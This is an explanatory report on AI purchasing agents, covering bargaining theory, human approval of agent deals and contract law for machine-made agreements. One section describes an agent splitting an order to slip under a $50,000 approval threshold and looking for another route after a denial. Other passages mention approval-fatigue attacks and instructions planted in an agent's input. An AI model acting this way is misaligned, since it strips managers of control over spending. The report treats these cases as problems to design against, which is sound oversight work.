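Cognizant bans agents from filling in the binding figures partly to stop them gaming the arbiter. But the buyer and the seller can still give false limits, and Cognizant says its system has no safeguard against this. The table shows what happens if the buyer states a limit of $930 instead of $1,000, if the seller states $990 instead of $910, and if both do.

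| Buyer's stated ceiling | Seller's stated floor | Price | Buyer's true gain | Seller's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $910 | $955 | $45 | $45 |
| $930 | $910 | $920 | $80 | $10 |
| $1,000 | $990 | $995 | $5 | $85 |
| $930 | $990 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

A buyer that understates its ceiling by $70 pays $35 less if the seller is honest. If the seller bluffs too, both sides lose a deal worth $90. Since neither knows what the other will state, each has to weigh a better price against a higher risk of no deal.

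Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) worked out how far each side should bluff under this kind of midpoint rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. Suppose each side knows its own limit but thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from $630 to $1,050. In the equilibrium they describe, neither side can do better by changing its approach, and anyone with a chance of a deal states the following figures:

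- stated ceiling = ⅔ × true ceiling + $245
- stated floor = ⅔ × true floor + $315

The buyer with a true ceiling of $1,000 would state about $912, and the seller with a true floor of $910 would state about $922. They miss a deal by $10 even though the buyer's true ceiling is $90 above the seller's true floor. A deal happens only if ⅔ × ceiling + $245 is at least ⅔ × floor + $315, so the true gap must be at least $105, a quarter of the $420 range. If the seller's floor were $880, the gap would be $120 and they would agree on about $907.

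In this example, about 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fail. These are the deals with the smallest gains, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the total possible gain. Real agents may bluff more or less. The result also depends on what each side believes about the other, and a wider range of uncertainty means a larger gap is needed for a deal.

### Why a better formula would not solve the problem

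A program can use a simple rule that makes honesty the best strategy in a single deal. If the buyer's stated ceiling is at least the seller's stated floor, the buyer pays the floor and the seller receives the ceiling. Understating its ceiling would not change the price the buyer pays, but could lose it a good deal. The same is true for a seller that overstates its floor.

In Cognizant's example, the buyer would pay $910 and the seller would receive $1,000, so the arbiter would have to add $90, the entire surplus. A buyer and seller could also collude to defraud the arbiter. They could state a ceiling of $5,000, pay the arbiter $910, collect $5,000 from it, and split the difference.

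Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can avoid this kind of subsidy while keeping the other advantages. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller who each know only their own limit, when the possible limits overlap so that neither can be sure a deal makes sense. In these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

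- complete every deal that would benefit both sides
- make honest statements the best choice for each side
- leave neither side worse off, on average, for taking part
- work without money from outside

An entry fee could recover the subsidy, but a fee that high would drive away some of the traders. In the example with limits from $630 to $1,050, the midpoint rule achieves 84% of the possible gains in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis shows that no unsubsidised procedure can do better.

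The theorem also applies to human mediators. A mediator who asks for both limits in private still depends on what the companies tell her, and they have the same reasons to bluff. She may get closer to the truth by asking for evidence, such as the supplier's cost records. She may also add terms that increase the surplus, which makes the companies more likely to reach a deal even if they bluff somewhat.

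A fixed price avoids the temptation to bluff because nothing either side says can change it. The program sets a price, and each side answers yes or no. In the same example, a price of $840 would capture 75% of the possible gains, although the Santa Cruz trip would not go ahead because the seller needs $910. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that this approach loses at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. A fixed price also reveals less than the midpoint rule, since each side learns only whether the other said yes.

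More competition helps too. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. With ten suppliers, one that overstates the lowest price it would accept is likely to lose the order to another, unless all ten keep their prices high together. The paper also found that fully efficient trade between one buyer and one seller can be possible if how much people value an item depends on how rich they are. This is unlikely to help a manufacturer buying components, because a dollar is worth about the same to it whether or not the deal goes through.

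### Mediator or arbiter?

For small, standard purchases, a coded arbiter is the only realistic choice, since a human mediator would cost more than most of these deals are worth. Coded arbiters are less suited to a supply contract with twenty negotiable terms. Cognizant's formula, for example, is based only on price and leaves out timing, quality, cancellation terms and risk, and any change in requirements needs a new deal.

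The arbiter always gives the same price for the same figures, but a buyer that sees only its own figure cannot check the calculation. Suppose the company running the arbiter secretly gave sellers 60% of the surplus. The price in Cognizant's example would be $910 + 0.6 × $90 = $964. The buyer, expecting an even split, would assume that the seller's floor was $928 and have no reason to complain. Publishing the code solves this only if someone can confirm that the company is running the published version.

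The company also needs revenue, and if it takes a commission on each sale, it has a reason to favour the sellers that bring it the most business. Cognizant expects that third-party companies trusted by both sides would have to run such arbiters, and warns that an arbiter could become a chokepoint for the market. A shop that disliked the arbiter's terms might then have no alternative.

Human mediators have a similar conflict of interest. A retailer with thousands of suppliers may need a mediator every week, while a small supplier may need one once in ten years, so a mediator who wants more work has reason to keep the retailer happy. The two sides could share the fee and let an independent body choose the mediator, but the retailer would still have some influence if it could object to mediators whose past proposals it disliked.

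A mediator also learns more secrets than an arbiter does. She may know that the supplier is short of cash, and a careless remark about it could cost the supplier far more than a leaked price floor would. But her proposal doesn't follow a formula, so the buyer could not work out the supplier's exact floor from an offer of $89 with early payment.

Companies could use both, with the arbiter handling routine orders and a person taking over when it finds no deal. But if both sides know that a mediator will give them a second chance, bluffing in the first round is less risky, and more cases will reach the mediator. A fee for calling her would discourage this. The companies could also keep their sealed prices fixed and let her change only other terms, such as payment dates and delivery. In the Santa Cruz example, she would then have to find changes to the trip worth at least $60 to the two sides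 together, the gap between the stated limits of $930 and $990.

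## Human approval before an agent commits

The principal can keep the final decision whether two agents settle on a price themselves or take one from a mediator or an arbiter. For example, a buyer's agent might negotiate $91 a unit, but the order isn't binding until a purchasing manager approves it. Companies that use AI agents already rely heavily on people in this way. A study of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Project Deal did not require human approval, and Anthropic itself said this was not a model for real use.

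### Four approval designs

| Design | What the approver sees | How long the offer stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Every deal | The final terms of each order | Until the approver answers, perhaps the next working day |
| Above a threshold | The final terms of orders over, say, $50,000 | The same for large orders, while small ones bind at once |
| Plan in advance | The agent's intended suppliers, limits and trade-offs, before talks begin | No extra time, if the deal fits the plan |
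| Exceptions only | Orders that software has flagged, with the reason | Until the approver answers, for flagged orders only |

An order that is waiting for approval needs its own status in the negotiation protocol, such as "agreed at $91, awaiting approval until noon on Thursday". If the manager doesn't respond by the deadline, the order should count as refused. Otherwise the company could be committed to an order that the manager never saw because they were on holiday. If the supplier has to hold its price for a day during the wait, the manufacturer can accept if the price of copper rises and buy elsewhere if it falls. A supplier that notices this will charge more or set a shorter deadline, which gives the manager less time to decide.

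Approving a plan avoids the wait because nobody has made an offer yet. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a version of this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can show users its plan and let them edit it before work starts. A purchasing plan might list the suppliers the agent will approach and the latest delivery date it may accept. An engineer who knows the production schedule could correct that date before the talks begin. But someone reviewing the plan can't tell whether the agent will settle at $97 when it could have got $91.

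Reviewing only exceptions works only as well as the method used to identify them. Ordinary code can flag a new supplier, changed bank details or a price 5% above the last order. The review has to come before the agent commits, because afterwards the reviewer can only ask the supplier to cancel.

With any of these designs, the approver needs to see what the deal will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a technical command but not its effect. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. For the component order, a useful request would show the delivery date, the best offer the agent turned down and any change since last month's order.

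The rejected offer matters because approvers tend to focus on what the agent is doing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped avoid the manipulative designs, but the supervisors concentrated on the path the agent chose and became less aware of the manipulation around it.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a retailer's agents reach 10,000 deals a day and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing every deal would take about 333 hours a day, which is enough work for about 42 people working eight hours each. Reviewing 2% of the deals would take under seven hours, which one person could manage.

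The saving depends on choosing the right 2% of deals to review. If 100 of the 10,000 deals are bad, a random 2% will contain about two of them. One reviewer will see most of the bad deals only if software identifies them first.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. At 10,000 deals a day, the first system would need 17 reviewers and the second would need 13.

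Daily averages also don't show how long offers wait when many arrive at once. If 60 offers arrive together, one reviewer needs two hours to review them, and if each offer lasts an hour, half will expire before they are reviewed.

### Splitting an order to avoid review

An agent can easily get around an approval threshold by splitting an order. Suppose the manufacturer requires approval for orders above $50,000, and its agent has agreed to buy 1,000 units at $91 each. The agent orders 500 units for $45,500 in the morning and another 500 in the afternoon, and no manager sees either order.

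An agent can get around an approval requirement without trying to deceive anyone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that agents look for another route after a person denies a request. If a person rejects a large order, an obvious route would be to place two smaller ones. The supplier can also split the purchase by quoting in lots of 500, or by selling the parts through one subsidiary and the tooling through another.

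A cumulative limit solves most of this problem. The manufacturer's system adds up its agents' orders and requires a manager's approval once the total passes $50,000 in any 30-day period. The afternoon order would bring the total to $91,000, so it would need approval.

The details decide whether the limit works:

- A total for each supplier misses orders split between subsidiaries, and a total for each agent misses orders split between agents. The manufacturer needs totals for the item and for related suppliers too.
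- A total that restarts on the first of the month allows one order on 31 October and another on 1 November. A rolling 30-day total doesn't.
- The system has to count an order when the agent sends it. If it waits until the supplier confirms, two orders sent in the same second will each find a total of zero.

Even a good cumulative limit can trigger review too late. By the time the manager sees the afternoon order, the morning one may already bind the company, and 500 units may be useless without the other 500. The agent should therefore have to state the full quantity it intends to buy before it places the first order, and the system should compare that figure with the threshold.

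### How well people review what agents propose

Two problems recur in research on approval. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

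Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Having a person review the commands it let through would have added very little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 that the check missed.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, because it was making the automatic check the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. A manager spending the company's money might well do better than 13.6%. But figures from ordinary use also suggest that people pay little attention to individual requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Many individual requests are harmless, so the gap does not measure carelessness, but it suggests that people engage more with a plan.

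A bad deal usually looks plausible, like the coding mistakes in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people working with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 27.8% of those tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

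Finding a defect took time and knowledge. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught one and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In purchasing, a comparable defect would be an order with a good price but a delivery date too late to keep the production line running. An approver who knows the schedule could catch it, but if each check takes four minutes instead of two, the retailer needs 84 reviewers.

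People without technical training approved actions much faster in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, three people could approve the retailer's 10,000 deals in an eight-hour day.

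Participants approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions. This figure includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed and many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the rate was 32%. About a third approved a $12 insurance policy and a $25 lounge pass, although the money was imaginary.

Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, including some they had earlier said it should never take. The comparison between groups is rough, because this group saw only the requests that its own rules produced. Still, "ask" is weaker protection than it sounds, and a company that knows it never wants an action taken should prohibit it in the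 mandate.

None of these studies tested people approving negotiated prices, but they give little reason to think that more approval requests improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in its models, sending that reviewer more decisions can make a system less safe. It used calculations rather than human subjects, so it doesn't establish the best rate of requests for a purchasing team.

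An attacker could also tire reviewers on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that cause approval fatigue or show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. A dishonest supplier might hide a costly contract change near the end of 200 trivial ones. A daily limit on the approval requests each counterparty can generate would help.

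Reviewers may lose the skills they need over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that heavy use of automation wears down the judgement that oversight depends on. They recommend rotating reviewers and maintaining their skills in the underlying work. For example, a purchasing manager who still negotiates some contracts each month is more likely to recognise a bad one.

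### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision.

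It also probably does not cover the component buyer's agent. The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a regulated product or has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals or the safe operation of critical infrastructure. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list. The duty might cover an agent that negotiated individual workers' pay, because the list includes decisions about the terms of work. Even then, it would not apply until December 2027.

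Payment rules in the EU and the UK come closer to requiring human approval. Strong customer authentication requires payers to prove who they are with two independent elements, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, the payer must also know the amount and the payee, which is difficult if an agent will choose both later. The article suggests that a customer might authenticate once when setting up the agent, or put certain merchants on a trusted list so that later payments to them need no further check. Whether either arrangement satisfies the rules will depend on how well it captures the customer's consent.

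This authentication protects against payments the customer did not authorise, but not against poor bargains. It can also come too late. If the supplier gives 30 days' credit, the manufacturer authenticates the payment a month after the order became binding.

Singapore launched guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as non-binding guidance for organisations. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing afterwards. It recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments above a set amount. In an accompanying case study, it advises companies to enforce approval through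 the system itself where they can, because an agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that automates office work. Dayos scored its IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. Purchases fit this scheme badly because only fully reversible actions qualify for automatic handling, and IMDA gives entering a contract as an example of something that may be hard to reverse. Applied strictly, this rule would send every order to a person, so a purchasing department would also have to consider how much it could lose.

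IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who never refuses anything may be careless, or the agent may be very good. The company could find out which by adding a few fake orders with known faults, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and counting how many the reviewer stops.

### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

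Requiring a person to approve every deal brings back the staff shortage that led large buyers to use negotiating agents. Solicitors Journal makes a similar point about payments, where users gain less efficiency the more actions they have to confirm.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every deal, but a much weaker one against requiring it for a few deals that are rare, costly or hard to undo. A reviewer who has two minutes for each of 200 orders a day would have ten minutes for each if there were only 40. The evidence on fatigue also supports reviewing fewer orders, as long as the software sends the reviewer the right ones.

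The threshold for human approval should be based on the most the company could end up owing, including penalties and automatic renewals, not just the quoted price. For example, a service at $200 a month with a five-year minimum term commits the buyer to $12,000. A right to cancel within 24 hours would reduce the number of orders that need approval in advance, though the supplier may charge for it.

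Small deals can still add up to a large loss. If the retailer overpays by $3 on each of the 9,800 orders that nobody reviews, it loses $29,400 a day. An approver who saw any one of those orders would probably let it through, so the retailer is more likely to find the loss by comparing average prices across suppliers and agents.

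## Who is bound by a deal that two machines made

Courts look for the parties' intention to make a deal, but they can hold people to terms that no human read. If a retailer's software agrees terms with its suppliers' software, and the retailer later discovers that it overpaid by $3 on each of thousands of orders, it will usually have to honour them, even if neither side's staff saw the terms.

### Why intention does not require reading

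Courts in common-law countries judge intention mostly by what a reasonable person would have understood from each side's words and conduct, so someone who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer refused to pay for a farmer's oats because he had wanted old oats and these were new. The judges held that his mistake about the oats would not release him, even if the farmer had noticed it, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

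The same approach works for machines. In 1971, the English judge Lord Denning described an automatic ticket machine as its owner's standing offer, which a customer accepts by putting in money. In 2007, an English court held that an insurer was bound by a policy that software had issued using criteria the insurers had set in advance, even though the insurer did not yet know the policy existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) when deciding whether two trading programs had made binding contracts.

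In each case, the owner formed its intention earlier, when it put the machine into use. By the same reasoning, the component manufacturer agrees to the order when it gives its agent a mandate and lets it negotiate. This reasoning is less convincing when a language model accepts a term that nobody at the company had thought about. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that older UN texts on electronic commerce do not deal adequately with AI's autonomy, and that differing national laws hinder the use of AI in international trade.

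An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Lawmakers have mostly treated software as a tool, and a company cannot easily argue that its tool lacked authority. When a human representative exceeds their authority, however, the principal can often escape the deal, especially if the other side should have known about the limit. A company may therefore find it harder to disown a purchase by its software than one by its purchasing manager.

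### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and then published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has ten short articles and covers both predictable programs and AI systems whose output can vary.

Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in its formation. The manufacturer could still rely on fraud, mistake or any other ordinary defence. Article 6 gives similar protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that change with outside data, such as a component price linked to the price of copper.

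Article 7 determines which person a system's actions are attributed to. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this, for example in the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If Muse bought a laptop, these factors would normally point to the shopper rather than Meta, although the shopper might still have a claim against Meta. A person cannot avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

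Article 8, which is optional for states, offers some relief from unexpected results. A party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

This is how the article might apply to the component order.

| What the buyer's agent does | Without Article 8 | With Article 8 |
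|---|---|---|
| Accepts $97 when $91 was available | The buyer pays | The buyer still pays, because $97 is an ordinary price |
| Accepts $103, above a ceiling the supplier never saw | The buyer pays | The buyer still pays, because the supplier had no reason to suspect an error |
| Accepts $103 after showing the supplier its $100 limit | The buyer may have a defence under national law | The supplier probably cannot enforce the price |
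| Agrees to $910 when similar parts cost about $90 | The buyer may have a defence under national law | The supplier probably cannot enforce the price |

A signed mandate that hides the ceiling therefore protects the buyer's bargaining position but weakens this defence. Testing an agent can also weaken the defence. UNCITRAL lists information about how a system works as one factor that may affect what its user should have expected. A manufacturer whose tests showed that its agent sometimes broke price limits would struggle to argue that a price of $103 was unforeseeable.

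The article also covers interference by third parties, so it could help a buyer whose agent followed instructions that an outsider had planted. A supplier that planted the instructions itself could hardly claim to have thought the buyer expected the result.

The Model Law leaves a lot to national law. Attributing a machine's action to a party does not settle whether that party is liable, and national rules on mistake, fraud, representation and unfair terms still apply. So do any rules that require companies to disclose that they use an automated system or how it works. The drafters considered a rule on how to judge a person's state of mind when a machine acted for them, but left that to the courts. However, under Article 10, a company cannot excuse a breach of the law merely by saying that it used an automated system.

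A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly recommended that states consider this one when they write laws on electronic commerce. According to the UN Information Service (2024), more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's other texts on electronic commerce. But in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time because lawmakers have other priorities. A company can check UNCITRAL's status table to see whether the country whose law governs its contract has enacted the model law.

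### What American law already provides

Under Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Every state has enacted it except New York, which has its own statute. A federal law of 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it.

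The American Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also leave courts free to take account of future programs that act autonomously.

The two texts differ more on errors. The American Act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 can cancel if the shop's system gave no chance to correct the error, as long as the shopper reports it promptly, handles the goods as required and has not benefited from them. The error has to be the individual's own, so the rule does not clearly help if the shopper's agent orders 11 by itself. It also does not protect two companies whose programs deal only with each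 other.

A second rule can help companies that have agreed on a way to catch errors. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier agree to confirm every quantity in a separate message. The manufacturer's system sends 1,000, a fault turns it into 10,000, and the supplier skips the confirmation that would have exposed the problem. The manufacturer can then avoid the effect of the error. In other cases under the Act, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

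A state statute probably already determines whether two American companies' agents can make a contract. It is harder to say what happens when the agents agree to something absurd. Article 8 would give legislators a specific rule for such cases, while the American Act mostly leaves them to judges.

### When programs traded at 250 times the market rate

The fullest judicial discussion of a deal made by two machines comes from a cryptocurrency dispute between Quoine and B2C2. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore and was also its main trader, making about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buy and sell orders. B2C2 traded there using its own software.

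On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs. The program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, few of the old orders remained.

Quoine's system then calculated from the remaining prices that two customers might not be able to repay the ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software was also short of market prices, so it used a fallback price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set to keep it running. It offered ether at about 10 bitcoins each, when the market rate was about 0.04.

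The programs made 13 trades. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoins for about 309 ether, which were worth roughly 12 bitcoins at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". The month before the trades, Quoine had posted a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that this notice was not part of the contract. A properly agreed clause with the same wording might have prevented the lawsuit.

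Quoine also argued that its customers had bought by mistake. Singapore law offers two ways out of a contract when only one side is mistaken. The contract is void if the mistake concerned a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. A court can also set it aside if the other side should have known and acted unconscionably. An earlier case applied the first rule to buyers who rushed to order laser printers that a website was selling for S$66 instead of S$3,854.

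Four of the five appeal judges decided that the trades should stand. They held that both programs had worked as designed, and that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would function properly but had not been mistaken about the terms.

The majority also considered whether B2C2 had known about any mistake. No person took part in the trades, so they looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. In their view, B2C2 would lose this protection if he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and had set out to exploit that. The time after he wrote the program matters because a programmer might learn of a fault later and leave the software running to profit from it.

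Boonen had thought a trade at the fallback price was possible but unlikely. The trial judge found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened. He had earlier lowered it from 50 bitcoins, which suggests he wasn't trying to take as much as possible. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the email little weight because it showed only what he knew after the contracts were made.

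The trial judge refused B2C2's request to make Quoine hand over the bitcoins, because their price had risen so much that this would cause Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2's remedy was therefore damages, which the court would assess separately.

### The dissenting judge's test

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about the terms as such, but he would have set the trades aside on grounds of fairness. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was in Boonen's email, which showed that he had seen at once that something had broken. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought their owners should not have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

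He also thought that the majority's test required too much foresight from programmers. Boonen could not have known in 2016 that Quoine would mishandle a password change in 2017. Under the test, B2C2 was protected unless Boonen had believed that every possible trade at 10 bitcoins would be a mistake. A company might therefore benefit from giving little thought to its fallback prices, although the majority reduced that danger by also referring to what a programmer should have known.

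The majority's best reply is that people need to be able to rely on a trade. The companies had chosen a system that gave neither of them a final chance to reject one, and a court that added that chance afterwards would be changing their bargain. Other people can also come to depend on a trade very quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoins it had received.

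Mance would have allowed cancellation only if it did not harm the other side or an outsider who had relied on the deal. This seems workable for negotiated orders. If the manufacturer's agent agrees to $910 and the manufacturer reports it half an hour later, the supplier has probably not bought materials yet. The case for the majority's rule is stronger on a busy exchange, where a cancelled trade can disrupt many others.

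### An agent whose output nobody could predict

The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. This let the judges trace the price back to a decision by Boonen. A language model may give different answers to the same message, and nobody chooses those answers in advance. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, examines whose state of mind should count in that situation.

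The candidates are the company that trains the model, the company that builds the negotiating agent (if different), and the principal, who writes the agent's instructions. The majority referred to the programmer or "the person running the algorithm", which suggests that the company using the agent is a better choice than the model's developer, who knows nothing about component prices and makes no money from the order.

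Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes $910 instead of $91, and the supplier's agent accepts. The majority's first reason would no longer clearly apply, because the manufacturer's agent did not work as intended and the error is in the price itself. The case would then depend on what the supplier knew. If the supplier had told its agent to accept obvious pricing errors before anyone noticed them, a court could find that the supplier meant to exploit them.

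The case is harder if the supplier gave no such instruction but its agent's private notes read "probably a typo, accept quickly". Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but the law does not treat software as knowing anything, so a court might decide that nobody at the supplier knew of the mistake. Such a ruling would give companies a reason to keep people out of their negotiations. Low and Mik, two legal scholars whom the judges quoted, had raised much the same objection about automated trading. A court could still use the notes as evidence of how the system worked, though such notes can be unreliable.

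Mance's test avoids most of this problem because it depends on what a reasonable supplier would have concluded from a price ten times the usual one, and doesn't require finding a human who knew about the error. For language-model agents, that seems better than a test based on what their programmers had in mind. It still would not help a buyer that paid $97 instead of $91, because a reasonable supplier would see nothing wrong.

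Article 8 might lead to the same result, since it covers what the other side should have known. But it is unclear whether this means what a person would have noticed by reading the messages or what the company could have known when no one was reading them. On the facts of *Quoine*, it would also be unclear whether the word "irreversible" in the exchange's rules counted as an agreement to exclude the article.

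### European rules for consumers and terms for businesses

The European Law Institute (ELI), a body that drafts proposals for European law, adopted its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. These are suggestions for legislators and do not yet bind anyone. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner explain that the ELI's rules are much broader than the UN's Model Law because they cover both the contract under which a company supplies the assistant and the purchases the assistant makes.

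An interim ELI report from 2023 set out the thinking behind these rules. It proposed that whoever deploys an automated system should be liable for what it does. It also proposed that consumers should be able to set their assistant's parameters, or at least know which ones the provider has already set, and that providers should disclose conflicts of interest. These proposals depend on each other, because it is hard to justify making a shopper pay for an assistant's choice if the provider secretly set it to favour one shop.

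ELI and UNCITRAL are also jointly drafting contract terms that businesses can adopt without waiting for new laws. The May 2026 version is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved. Two companies could include the terms in a framework agreement covering all their later orders, or a marketplace could include them in its rules for users.

The draft deals mainly with control and liability. Each company would promise to use only agreed types of system and to set them up in line with the contract. Neither could challenge a deal solely because no authorised person supervised it. If a company used a system not on the agreed list, one option would make it accept the results and compensate the other side for any losses. The draft has no term requiring a company to disclose which model it uses or who pays its provider, so companies that want one would have to write it themselves.

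The companies also have to define an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions: an action outside the limits in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the user's own settings. Under the last definition, the manufacturer could disown a price of $103 because of a private $100 setting the supplier had never seen. The first definition is safer for the supplier, but the manufacturer would not want to put its real ceiling in the contract. The companies could instead agree that any price below $50 or above $150 is unexpected. This would cover a price of $910 without revealing either side's limit.

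The draft then has four options for what happens next.

| Option | Effect of an unexpected outcome |
|---|---|
| A | The agent's user does not have to honour it |
| B | The user must object promptly, and both sides decide together whether to release it |
| C | The user does not have to honour it, but must promptly give notice that it is rejecting or accepting the deal |
| D | The user can reject it, but loses that right without prompt notice |

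Options C and D let the user decide whether to keep the deal. A manufacturer whose agent ordered copper parts by mistake could wait until the next morning, then keep the order if the price of copper had risen and reject it if the price had fallen. The companies should therefore replace the word "prompt" with a fixed period, perhaps two hours for goods with volatile prices. Option B prevents this speculation, but a supplier that stands to gain from an error has little reason to agree to cancel the deal.

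These terms can bind only the companies that accept them. For example, if the supplier has already sold the manufacturer's debt to a bank, a private agreement about unexpected outcomes might not settle the bank's rights.

### Proving what the terms were

Most disputes will probably be less dramatic than a trade at 250 times the market rate. Suppose the agents agree on 1,000 units at $91 each, with delivery by 2 November. The parts arrive on 20 November, and the manufacturer claims $30,000 for lost production. The supplier replies that its standard terms limit any claim to 10% of the order, or $9,100. The manufacturer thinks the terms did not include this limit when its agent placed the order. The negotiation logs may show the price and delivery date but contain only a link to the standard terms, which may have changed since.

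The Legal Context Protocol is meant to prevent that kind of argument. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, launched it with the technology company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (AAA, 2026) describes the protocol as an open standard for finding and verifying a deal's terms, the consent to them and the procedure for disputes.

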